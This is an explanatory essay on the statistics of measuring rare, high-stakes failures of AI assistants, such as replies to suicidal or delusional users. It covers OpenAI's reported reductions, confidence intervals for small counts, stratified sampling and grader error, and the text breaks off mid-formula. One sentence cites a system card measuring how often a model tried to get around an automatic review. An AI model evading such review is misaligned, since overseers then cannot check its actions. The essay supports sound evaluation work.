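# Measuring how often deployed AI assistants fail in rare, high-stakes conversations, and whether the failures have been reduced

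## What a claimed percentage reduction says

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT reply to messages using a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Most of what people ask is harmless, but in a small share of conversations a bad reply can do serious harm, for example when someone mentions a plan for suicide, describes a delusion, or comes to rely on the assistant in place of friends and family. Among hundreds of millions of users, these high-stakes conversations happen many thousands of times a week. The companies that run assistants try to measure how often the replies fail, and when they release a new version they often publish a percentage by which failures have fallen. They use similar methods for other rare faults, such as deceiving the user, producing forbidden content, or taking damaging actions when the assistant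 works as an agent with access to software tools. Most of the published numbers concern mental health.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that an update to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, had cut replies that fall short of the company's desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. OpenAI compared the updated model, which went live on 3 October, with the version it had released on 15 August. The claim covers psychosis, mania and similar emergencies; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, by which OpenAI means an attachment to the assistant at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

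The percentage is a relative reduction, meaning the fall in a rate divided by the old rate. A fall from 10% to 4% is a 60% reduction, and so is a fall from 1% to 0.4%. The meaning of the figure also depends on what counts as a failure. OpenAI counted replies that "do not fully comply with desired behavior under our taxonomies", where the taxonomies are its written guides to good and bad replies. A reply could miss this strict standard without being dangerous, so a 65% fall in failures is not necessarily a 65% fall in dangerous replies.

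### Prevalence, failure rate and their product

Two separate rates determine how common bad replies are. Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages in a stated period that have a given feature, such as signs of suicidal intent. The failure rate is the share of the assistant's replies, within a stated set of conversations, that a grader marks as failing; the grader can be a clinician or another language model. Multiplying the two gives the share of all replies that are bad replies to a risky message:

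*bad replies as a share of all replies = prevalence × failure rate*

Two assistants can both cut their failure rates by 65% while one gives five times as many bad replies as the other, both before and after. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, which is 500 in every million. Suppose an assistant fails in 10% of its replies to those messages, a number I invented because the announcement doesn't give the real one. A 65% reduction would bring its bad replies down from 50 to 17 or 18. If the failure rate had started at 2%, the same reduction would have brought them down from 10 to 3 or 4.

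The share of all replies that are bad can also rise while the failure rate on risky messages falls. If the share of risky messages doubled and the failure rate on them dropped by 40%, bad replies would become 20% more common.

OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about which rate its percentages describe. For psychosis and mania, it reported failing responses "for challenging conversations related to mental health issues", which is a failure rate within risky conversations. For suicide and emotional reliance, it didn't specify a similar denominator. The natural reading is that these are also failure rates within risky conversations, but if OpenAI counted failures as a share of all replies, a drop in the number of suicidal users would have improved the suicide figure even if the model hadn't changed.

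The suicide figure also has more than one cause, since OpenAI credited it to "additional safeguards and the improved model." The company had widened access to crisis hotlines and begun rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so the 65% may describe the whole product better than it describes the October model.

### How many people

OpenAI estimated prevalence from production traffic, the real conversations users have with a released assistant. It used a detector, a classifier that flags conversations of a risky kind. Converting the percentages into numbers of people requires a count of users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). The conversions below come from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot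 mental health crisis*.

| Feature | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

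Shares of users and shares of messages are not interchangeable. A user counts once a week however many messages they send, and one risky message can be enough. If 100 users send 20 messages each, and one of them sends a single message about suicide, prevalence is 1% of users and 0.05% of messages. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the message figure also includes implicit signs and ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide with or without a plan. The share of users who show any sign of suicidal thinking is therefore at least 0.15%, and probably higher. OpenAI did not report prevalence per conversation or the total number of messages, so the last column cannot be converted into a count.

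Adding up the rows is also a mistake because, as OpenAI noted, some users show more than one kind of risk. Futurism reported that 2.4 million people confide suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, probably by adding the 1.2 million users with a strong emotional attachment to the 1.2 million with suicidal plans. The period also matters, because the monthly number is larger than the weekly one unless the same people are in crisis every week.

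### Production traffic, test sets and clinicians

OpenAI supported its claim with estimates from production traffic, scores on hard-case test sets, and ratings by psychiatrists and psychologists. A hard-case test set is a fixed set of conversations that the developer chose because they are likely to make a model fail. Each set had more than 1,000 conversations, and a language model did the grading.

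| Area | Production traffic: fall in failures | Test set: compliant replies, August to October | Test set: fall in failures | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% (n = 677) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% (n = 630) |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% (n = 507) |

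OpenAI published the test results as rates of compliance. To compare them with the other columns one has to turn them round: if compliance rises from 27% to 92%, failures fall from 73% to 8%, and 65 points out of 73 is a reduction of 89%. (That the rise in compliance is also 65 points is a coincidence, and has nothing to do with the 65% in production traffic.)

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more exact scores. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. The mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 and the emotional reliance score from 0.507 to 0.976, close to the rounded figures in the announcement. The addendum has two self-harm tests, and neither matches the announcement's rise from 77% to 91%. The score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 for users who express an intent to harm themselves, and from 0.805 to 0.890 for requests for self-harm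 instructions, which means failures fell by 47% and 44%. The announcement's 61% reduction must therefore come from another set of conversations or another way of scoring them.

OpenAI built the test sets around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warned that the error rates are not representative of average production traffic. ChatGPT could therefore mishandle far fewer than 9% of suicidal users in production, even with a score of 91% on the suicide test.

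In the clinicians' column, the baseline for the October model is GPT-4o, an older model, rather than the August version of GPT-5. The three values of n add up to 1,814, and OpenAI said the clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 model responses, so n is probably the number of responses. OpenAI did not say how many came from each model. The clinicians agreed with one another in 71 to 77% of cases.

The clinicians' figures and the production figures fit together badly. If both applied to the same conversations, the October model would fail on emotional reliance 58% as often as GPT-4o and 20% as often as the August GPT-5. The August model would then have failed 2.9 times as often as GPT-4o. The same calculation gives 1.7 times for mental health and 1.4 times for suicide. The August model may really have been worse than GPT-4o, but the conversations, the graders and possibly the standards of failure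 all differed, and these differences probably explain at least part of the gap. Settling the question would require comparing all three models on the same material, which the announcement does not do.

All the columns show change in the same direction. This is decent evidence that replies in these conversations improved, but much weaker evidence for any particular size of improvement.

### What the announcement omits

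The most important missing number is the failure rate in production, before or after the update. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the assistant went from failing in a third of risky conversations to failing in an eighth, or from one in a hundred to one in three hundred. Both are reductions of about 65%, but they would warrant different reactions. The clinicians' percentages have the same gap, because OpenAI published how much undesired replies fell but not what share of replies the clinicians rejected.

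OpenAI also gave no sample sizes for the production figures. A fall from 20 failing replies to 7 is a 65% reduction, and so is a fall from 2,000 to 700, but the first is much more likely to arise by chance. Researchers usually convey this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated from a sample by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. None of the figures has one, and OpenAI did not state the dates over which it measured production traffic. For long conversations, it reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on a new set of difficult cases, but the text includes no earlier score from which to calculate a change.

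OpenAI was fairly open about other weaknesses. It described the prevalences as initial estimates that "may change materially" as its definitions and methods develop and its users' behaviour changes. It wrote that because the conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the numbers. It acknowledged that a detector sensitive enough to be useful also flags some conversations it shouldn't, and compared this to testing for a rare disease. It added that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. That caveat raises doubts about a claim of change over time, though OpenAI did not suggest that its methods had changed between August and October.

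AI companies also choose which of their results to publish. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Irina Raicu quotes a warning from Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". This is a reason to want the underlying numbers for the 65% claim, though it isn't evidence that the claim is wrong.

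### Newer figures

Platformer hoped for updated data within six months or a year, but the October 2025 prevalences appear to be the latest that OpenAI has published. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalences. In April, Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), which lists an article from the health publication STAT, still gave the October 2025 figures of 0.07% and 0.15%. OpenAI released data on teenagers in October 2026, but the figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) are about usage time. Teenagers used the chatbot for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for over three hours at a stretch.

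OpenAI has, however, published absolute rates of bad replies (prevalence times failure rate) for some of its models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a uniform sample of ChatGPT traffic and used a language model to grade the assistant's replies for disallowed content. Bad replies on self-harm fell from 5.6 per 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5 to 5.5 for GPT-5.1, 5.0 for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 for GPT-5.4. But from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, bad replies on mental health rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000, and those on emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1.

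On the newer measure, two of the three areas got worse in that step, one of them by a factor of two and a half. Each rate is the product of how often such conversations occur and how often the model answers them badly, so it can't show whether the model had begun to answer worse or more users had begun to rely on it emotionally. These rates do not contradict the October announcement, because they concern the "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, while the announcement concerned the default model. The sample also left out several kinds of traffic, including business accounts and conversations with attached files, and "disallowed content" is a different standard from full compliance with a taxonomy. Dividing 5.6 bad replies per 100,000 by the 50 suicidal messages per 100,000 that OpenAI estimated in 2025 gives about 11%, but this is nearly meaningless as a failure rate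 because the models, standards and samples all differ.

### An improvement of 50%

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) described training and short "safety summaries" of earlier chats that help the model notice risk as it builds up. OpenAI reported that the model's rate of safe responses had "improved by 50%" in tests with long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant that spanned several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI published neither the starting rates nor the final ones.

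An improvement of 50% in the share of safe replies can be relative or absolute. A relative rise multiplies the old share by one and a half, so that 40% becomes 60%. An absolute rise adds 50 percentage points, so that 40% becomes 90%. The relative reading is the more usual one for this phrasing, but it still leaves the effect on failures wide open. If safe replies go from 40% to 60%, failures go from 60% to 40% and have fallen by a third. If safe replies go from 60% to 90%, failures go from 40% to 10% and have fallen by three quarters. From 10% to 15%, failures fall by only about 6%. In general, if the old share of safe replies is *s* and the relative improvement is *g*, failures fall by

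*g* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

and the result depends heavily on *s*, the number that OpenAI left out.

The result of the October 2025 mental-health test, for which both rates are public, could have been reported in several ways. Compliance rose by 65 percentage points, or by 241% relative to where it started, and failures fell by 89%. These figures are just as easy to confuse when failures are rare, but then the relative fall in failures is larger than the relative rise in good replies. If an assistant's failure rate falls by 65%, from 10% to 3.5%, its rate of good replies rises from 90% to 96.5%, a relative increase of only 7%.

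The May figures imply that, before the update, the model failed in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm conversations in OpenAI's test. The share of safe replies cannot exceed 100%, so it can rise by 50% in relative terms only if it started at two thirds or less. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the share started at one half or less. OpenAI designed these difficult cases to emulate high-risk situations, and the failure rate among real users may be very different.

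## How many conversations it takes to measure a rare failure

If a company grades the same number of replies before and after an update, a drop from 20 failures to 7 is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 17% to 85%. For a drop from 2,000 to 700, the range is 62% to 68%. The width of the range depends mainly on the number of failures in the sample, and when failures are rare, collecting enough of them takes a great many conversations. The calculations below assume a perfect grader, and grading mistakes add further error.

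### The error of a single rate

Suppose a company picks *n* replies at random and *K* of them fail. If every reply fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, then *K* follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. Each reply contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance of the count is *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *n* gives the estimated rate, *K*/*n*, and its standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the true rate) is

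*√( p(1 − p) / n )*

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every test score, along with the number of questions.

For a rare failure, 1 − *p* is nearly 1, and the standard error divided by the failure rate is about 1/√*K*. A sample with 100 failures therefore has a relative error of about 10%, whether the failures came from ten thousand replies or ten million. A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many replies to measure equally well.

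The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 5.6 bad replies on self-harm per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5, from a sample of about 200,000. The sample contained only about 11 bad replies, and the interval runs from roughly 2 to 9 per 100,000.

### No failures at all

The formula does not work when *K* is zero, because the estimated standard error is then also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position*. Using it, we would conclude with certainty from 20 replies without a failure that the model never fails.

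A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* replies pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, an article on early medical trials, gives the exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a series of operations without complications. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If 3,000 replies contain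 no failures, the bound is 0.1%, but if only 300 of them went to teenagers, the bound for teenagers is 1%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score shows only that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.57%. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get a perfect score 59% of the time. It takes about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to below 5%.

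Clean results are even weaker evidence of improvement. Kaur compares a failure rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%, a halving that a company might announce. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it is almost no evidence for either. By Kaur's formula, a clean run would need about 4,600 prompts to be one-tenth as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

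Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ran into this problem with Qwen3-8B, a small language model that they had trained to write more secure code. A sample of 2,000 attempts typically contained no failures, whether it came from the original model or the retrained one. Both failure rates were therefore probably below 0.15%, but samples of that size couldn't show whether the training had helped. Finding out by direct counting took a few hundred thousand attempts. They also cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model tried to get around an automatic review in 0.0% of samples. A zero like that is only informative alongside the number of samples, because the upper bound on the failure rate depends only on that number.

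### Intervals for small counts

The standard interval also does badly when there are a few failures. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, close to the intended 95%, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. On average, 592 trials produce 2.96 failures. When a sample has exactly one failure, the interval's upper limit, expressed as a number of failures, is just below 2.96. Such samples occur about 15% of the time, and their intervals contain the true rate with 591 trials but miss it with 592.

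The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson devised in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the rate at which *K* or more failures would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the rate at which *K* or fewer failures would. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, often more, and Brown and colleagues consider it wastefully wide.

The Jeffreys interval starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate before seeing the data. The Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½. After *K* failures in *n* replies, it becomes a beta distribution with parameters *K* + ½ and *n* − *K* + ½, and the interval is the middle 95% of this new distribution. For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either this interval or Wilson's, which is similar. For tests of language models, Bowyer and colleagues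 recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one.

For rare failures in a large sample, the table gives the range for the expected number of failures. Dividing that range by *n* gives the range for the failure rate.

| Failures seen | Standard | Exact | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.1 to 4.7 |
| 7 | 1.8 to 12.2 | 2.8 to 14.4 | 3.1 to 13.7 |
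| 20 | 11.2 to 28.8 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 12.6 to 30.3 |
| 100 | 80.4 to 119.6 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 81.8 to 121.1 |

Once there are 100 failures, the choice of method hardly matters. With zero failures, the exact interval has an upper limit of 3.7, compared with 3 from the rule of three, because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance that the true value lies above the limit, while the rule of three allows 5%. The Jeffreys limit of 2.5 is uncomfortably low, and Brown and colleagues suggest using the exact limit instead.

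### The ratio of two rates

A relative reduction is one minus the ratio of the new rate to the old one. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference, and the variances of two independent quantities add when one subtracts them. Since the relative error of a rare rate is about 1/√*K*, the variance of its logarithm is about 1/*K*. (More precisely it is 1/*K* − 1/*n*, a correction that matters only when failures are fairly common.) For failure counts *K*₁ before the update and *K*₂ after it, the 95% interval for the ratio is

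*ratio × exp( ±1.96 √(1/K₁ + 1/K₂) )*

The smaller failure count contributes most of the variance in the estimated log ratio of failure rates. With 20 failures before an update and 7 after, the variance terms are 1/20 and 1/7, and the second is almost three times the first. The more an update reduces failures, the less precisely the relative reduction can be estimated from the same number of conversations.

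The formula shows which changes in Williams and colleagues' production figures were larger than chance would explain. They sampled about 200,000 conversations each for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4, so one can work out approximate counts.

| Change in bad replies per 100,000 | Approximate counts | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4: 5.6 to 3.7 | 11 and 26 | 0.66 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
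| Mental health, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4: 3.5 to 5.2 | 7 and 36 | 1.5 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| Emotional reliance, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4: 12.6 to 32.1 | 25 and 225 | 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.9 |

Only the rise in emotional reliance is clearly not due to chance. The apparent improvement on self-harm and the apparent decline on mental health could both be due to sampling error.

Suppose the company wants to confirm a 65% reduction from GPT-5's rate on self-harm, from 5.6 to 1.96 per 100,000. It wants to know the ratio of the two rates to within a factor of 1.5 either way, so that it can say the reduction was between about 48% and 77%. Then 1.96 √(1/*K*₁ + 1/*K*₂) must equal the logarithm of 1.5, which is 0.405, so 1/*K*₁ + 1/*K*₂ must be 0.0428. (The 1.96 in this formula matches the new rate only by coincidence.) With *n* replies per model, the expected counts are 0.000056*n* and 0.0000196*n*. The company would therefore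 need about 1.6 million graded replies per model, with about 90 failures from the old model and 32 from the new one. Narrowing the factor to 1.2 would take about 8 million per model.

Showing that there was any reduction at all takes fewer replies. With 490,000 replies per model, if the failure rate truly fell by 65%, the interval would have about an 80% chance of excluding no change. With 240,000, the chance is about 50%.

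The comparison becomes more precise if both models answer the same conversations, because both will fail on some of them. This is possible on a test set but not in live traffic. Miller recommends analysing such paired results together. For the ratio of two rare rates, pairing reduces the variance by 2*B*/(*K*₁*K*₂), where *B* is the number of conversations on which both models fail. If the old model had also failed on 20 of the 32 conversations the new model failed on, the required sample would shrink by about a third, to 1.1 million.

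### Grading only the risky conversations

Almost all of those 1.6 million replies answer harmless messages, so far fewer need grading if a detector first picks out the messages about suicide. The table shows the sample size needed to measure a 65% reduction, again to within a factor of 1.5, assuming that the detector is perfect and that 0.05% of messages are risky (OpenAI's 2025 estimate for suicidal thinking).

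| Fall in the failure rate | Replies to grade, per model | Messages to screen, per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 to 1.96 per 100,000 of all replies | 1.6 million | none |
| 10% to 3.5% of replies to risky messages | 850 | 1.7 million |
| 1% to 0.35% of replies to risky messages | 9,000 | 18 million |

The first two rows describe nearly the same situation, since 10% of 0.05% is 5 per 100,000, and they need nearly the same number of failures. With screening, the company still has to look through the same number of messages, but an inexpensive classifier does most of the reviewing, which makes grading by people practical.

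Because OpenAI chose not to publish its starting rate, outsiders also can't work out how large a sample the 65% figure would have needed, as the third row shows.

### Weighted samples

No real detector is perfect, so a company that grades only flagged conversations will miss the failures in the rest. A stratified sample covers both. The company divides its conversations into groups, or strata, grades a large share of the flagged group and a small share of the unflagged group, and then multiplies each failure by the number of conversations it represents:

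*estimated failures = N₁ × (K₁/n₁) + N₂ × (K₂/n₂)*

Subscript 1 marks the flagged group and subscript 2 the unflagged group. For each group, *N* is the number of conversations, *n* is the number the company graded, and *K* is the number of failures among those graded. Williams and colleagues propose using stratified sampling in future versions of their method to reach rarer failures. Importance sampling uses similar weights for outputs drawn from a deliberately altered model.

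The weights remove the bias from oversampling, but they can be very large. Suppose a detector flags 5,000 conversations and leaves 10 million unflagged, and the company grades 1,000 from each group. If it finds 100 failures among the flagged conversations, each represents 5, for an estimated 500. A single failure among the unflagged conversations would represent 10,000 and raise the estimated total from 500 to 10,500. The exact interval for the unflagged group alone would run from about 250 to 56,000 failures.

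Suppose the company does this before and after an update, and only the sample from before the update contains an unflagged failure. The estimate falls from 10,500 to 500, a reduction of 95%, even if the model fails just as often as it did before. If neither sample contains an unflagged failure, the estimates look stable, but by the rule of three there could still be up to 30,000 failures among the unflagged conversations. Lowering that limit to 500 would take a sample of 60,000 graded unflagged conversations with no failures.

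For a fixed amount of grading, the estimate is most precise when each group's share is proportional to *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of conversations in the group and *p* is its failure rate. If 10% of the flagged conversations and 1 in 100,000 of the unflagged ones contain a failure, about 95% of the grading should go to the unflagged group. A company that splits its grading evenly is grading too many flagged conversations, unless it only wants to know how the model does on those. It can also divide the unflagged group by the detector's score and sample more heavily from conversations just below the flagging threshold. Failures are most likely there, and each one found would then carry a smaller weight.

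### Several messages from one person

All these formulas treat replies as independent. Someone in crisis may send dozens of messages in an evening, and an assistant that has gone along with a delusion once is likely to do so again a few messages later. Twenty bad replies to one person are therefore much weaker evidence about the overall rate than twenty bad replies to twenty people.

If each user contributes *m* messages, and the outcomes for one user's messages have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective sample size is

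*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

With 1,000 messages from 50 users, 20 from each, and a correlation of 0.3, the sample is worth about 150 independent messages. When groups differ in size, Miller uses a clustered standard error. It adds to the ordinary variance a term for every pair of results from the same group:

*SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × sum over pairs of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)*

where *s* is the score on an item, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. When results within a group tend to rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one, which is like losing eight ninths of the questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

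If the failures in the example with 1.6 million replies came in batches of three, each from one user, the error in the logarithm would be √3 times as large, and the factor of 1.5 would become a factor of 2. The clustered formula also needs many groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered intervals were too narrow in simulations with 100 or fewer results.

Clustering matters less in a small random sample of a huge volume of traffic, because few users will appear in it twice. It is a much more serious problem when a company grades every flagged message from a given week, or when researchers collect whole chat histories from a few volunteers. Sampling one message per user removes the problem but changes what is measured, because heavy users then count no more than anyone else.

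Conversations from the same week can also resemble one another. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions at the time. Grading more replies from the same week doesn't reduce this variation. Some of it may be sampling error, though, because the GPT-5 sample had only 11 bad replies on self-harm over 14 weeks, less than one a week.

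### A threshold for new kinds of failure

Williams and colleagues also wanted to know whether GPT-5.4 had developed kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. Before looking at the results, they registered a prediction that any new kind would occur in fewer than about 1 in 35,000 replies (0.00286%).

They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in the sample of about 700,000 replies. They also assumed there were at most 10 new kinds, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one above the threshold. The chance of missing any of 10 kinds is at most the sum of the chances of missing each, so they allowed 0.5% for each kind.

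The threshold is then the rate at which a kind has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. With so many replies and such a low rate, the count closely follows a Poisson distribution. A Poisson count with an average of 20 has a 0.5% chance of falling below 10, so the threshold is 20 out of 700,000, or 0.00286%.

The rule of three is a special case of this calculation. With one kind of failure, and an audit that needs only one occurrence to detect it, the required average is 3 instead of 20, and the threshold drops to 0.00043%. The limit of 10 kinds makes little difference, since allowing 100 would only raise the threshold to about 0.0034%. The number of occurrences needed to detect a new kind matters more, since requiring 20 would raise the threshold to about 0.0048%.

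The result therefore depends on the assumption that the audit misses nothing that appears 10 times. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from a single, fairly common behaviour that the audit would have caught in an earlier model. Even if the assumption holds, the threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 is high compared with the failure rates in the rest of this section. GPT-5.4's rate of bad replies on self-harm is 3.7 per 100,000, and a new failure two thirds as common could have gone unnoticed.

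OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that, for failures the company already knows how to recognise, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none.

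## Errors of detectors and graders

Grading more replies reduces the random error in a failure rate, but not the error from a detector that flags the wrong conversations or a grader that passes bad replies. Such mistakes push the rate in one direction, even in a sample of ten million. If a grader makes the same mistakes on the old and new models, the percentage reduction in failures usually looks smaller than it is, but if it catches a smaller share of the new model's failures, the reduction looks larger.

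### False alarms when true cases are rare

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flags that are true cases. A detector with high sensitivity and specificity can still have low precision, because precision also depends on how common the cases are.

Suppose OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users for psychosis and mania is exactly right. Then 700 of every million weekly users are true cases, and a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 630 of them. The table shows how many of the other 999,300 users it wrongly flags.

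| Specificity | False alarms per million users | Share of users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,993 | 1.06% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.16% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.07% | 86% |

At 99.9% specificity, the detector wrongly flags only one unaffected user in a thousand, but that is enough to more than double the apparent prevalence, and most of its flags are false alarms. A detector that checks every message needs even higher specificity. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, then each week it will wrongly flag about 5% of the people who send 50 messages.

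OpenAI's announcement does not say whether 0.07% is the share its detector flagged or an estimate corrected for false alarms. If it is the raw share, the detector's specificity must have been at least 99.93%, because false alarms can't outnumber the flags. The true prevalence could still be much lower than 0.07%. With a specificity of 99.95% and a sensitivity of 90%, for example, it would be about 0.02%.

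False alarms also lower the measured failure rate. Suppose the assistant fails in 10% of truly risky conversations and in none of the false alarms. At 39% precision, it fails in 3.9% of flagged conversations. If the company loosens the detector and its specificity drops to 99%, the assistant fails in only 0.6% of flagged conversations. The measured rate falls by 85% even though the assistant hasn't changed.

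The conversations a detector misses can also make the measured failure rate too low and an improvement look too large. An assistant is probably more likely to fail when a user only hints at suicide, and a detector is more likely to miss those conversations too. Suppose the detector misses one risky conversation in ten, and the assistant fails in half of the missed ones but only 5% of the detected ones. The measured failure rate is 5%, while the true rate is 9.5%. If an update then cuts failures by 65% in the detected conversations and changes nothing in the missed ones, the true rate falls by only 31%.

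### Working back to the true rate

Someone who knows the sensitivity (*Se*) and the specificity (*Sp*) can work back from the flagged share to the true one. Let *θ* be the true share of cases and *p* the share that the detector flags. The flags consist of the true cases it catches and the non-cases it gets wrong:

*p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)*

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives *p* = (1 − *Sp*) + *θ*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1), so

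*θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)*

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. With a flagged share of 0.163%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, it gives the true share of 0.07%. It also works for a grader, with *θ* as the true failure rate and *p* as the share of replies the grader marks as failing.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. Its main example is a grader that catches 70% of bad answers and passes 90% of good ones. This grader overestimates the failure rate when the true rate is below 25% and underestimates it when the true rate is above 25%. If 2% of answers are bad, it marks 11.2% as bad. In simulated tests of 1,000 answers, the usual 95% interval around the raw figure almost never contained the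 true rate, except at a few values. The corrected interval, which used 200 human labels, contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

The correction becomes unreliable when its denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is small. This quantity, called Youden's index or *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad replies equally often. Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the numerator, so at *J* = 0.1 an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. At *J* = 0, the flagged share contains no information about the true rate.

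When cases are rare, the corrected prevalence is imprecise even if *J* is high, because the numerator is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Suppose a company tests its detector on 10,000 unaffected users and finds ten false alarms. The exact interval for ten events is 4.8 to 18.4, so the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. With a flagged share of 0.163%, the corrected prevalence could then be anywhere from below zero to 0.13%. To estimate the true prevalence of 0.07% to within a fifth, the company would need about 240,000 labelled unaffected users.

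Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. If *n* is the number of replies the grader marked, and people have labelled *m*₁ failing replies and *m*₀ acceptable ones to measure its accuracy, the variance is

*[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²*

When failures are rare, *θ*² is tiny, so the uncertainty about specificity matters most, and most of the labelling should go to acceptable replies. By their rule for dividing the labelling, the detector with 99.9% specificity needs about 60 labelled acceptable replies for every labelled failure.

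### Human labels from the same replies

People can also regrade a random sample of the replies that the grader has already marked. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of grades:

*estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate overall − grader's rate in the sample)*

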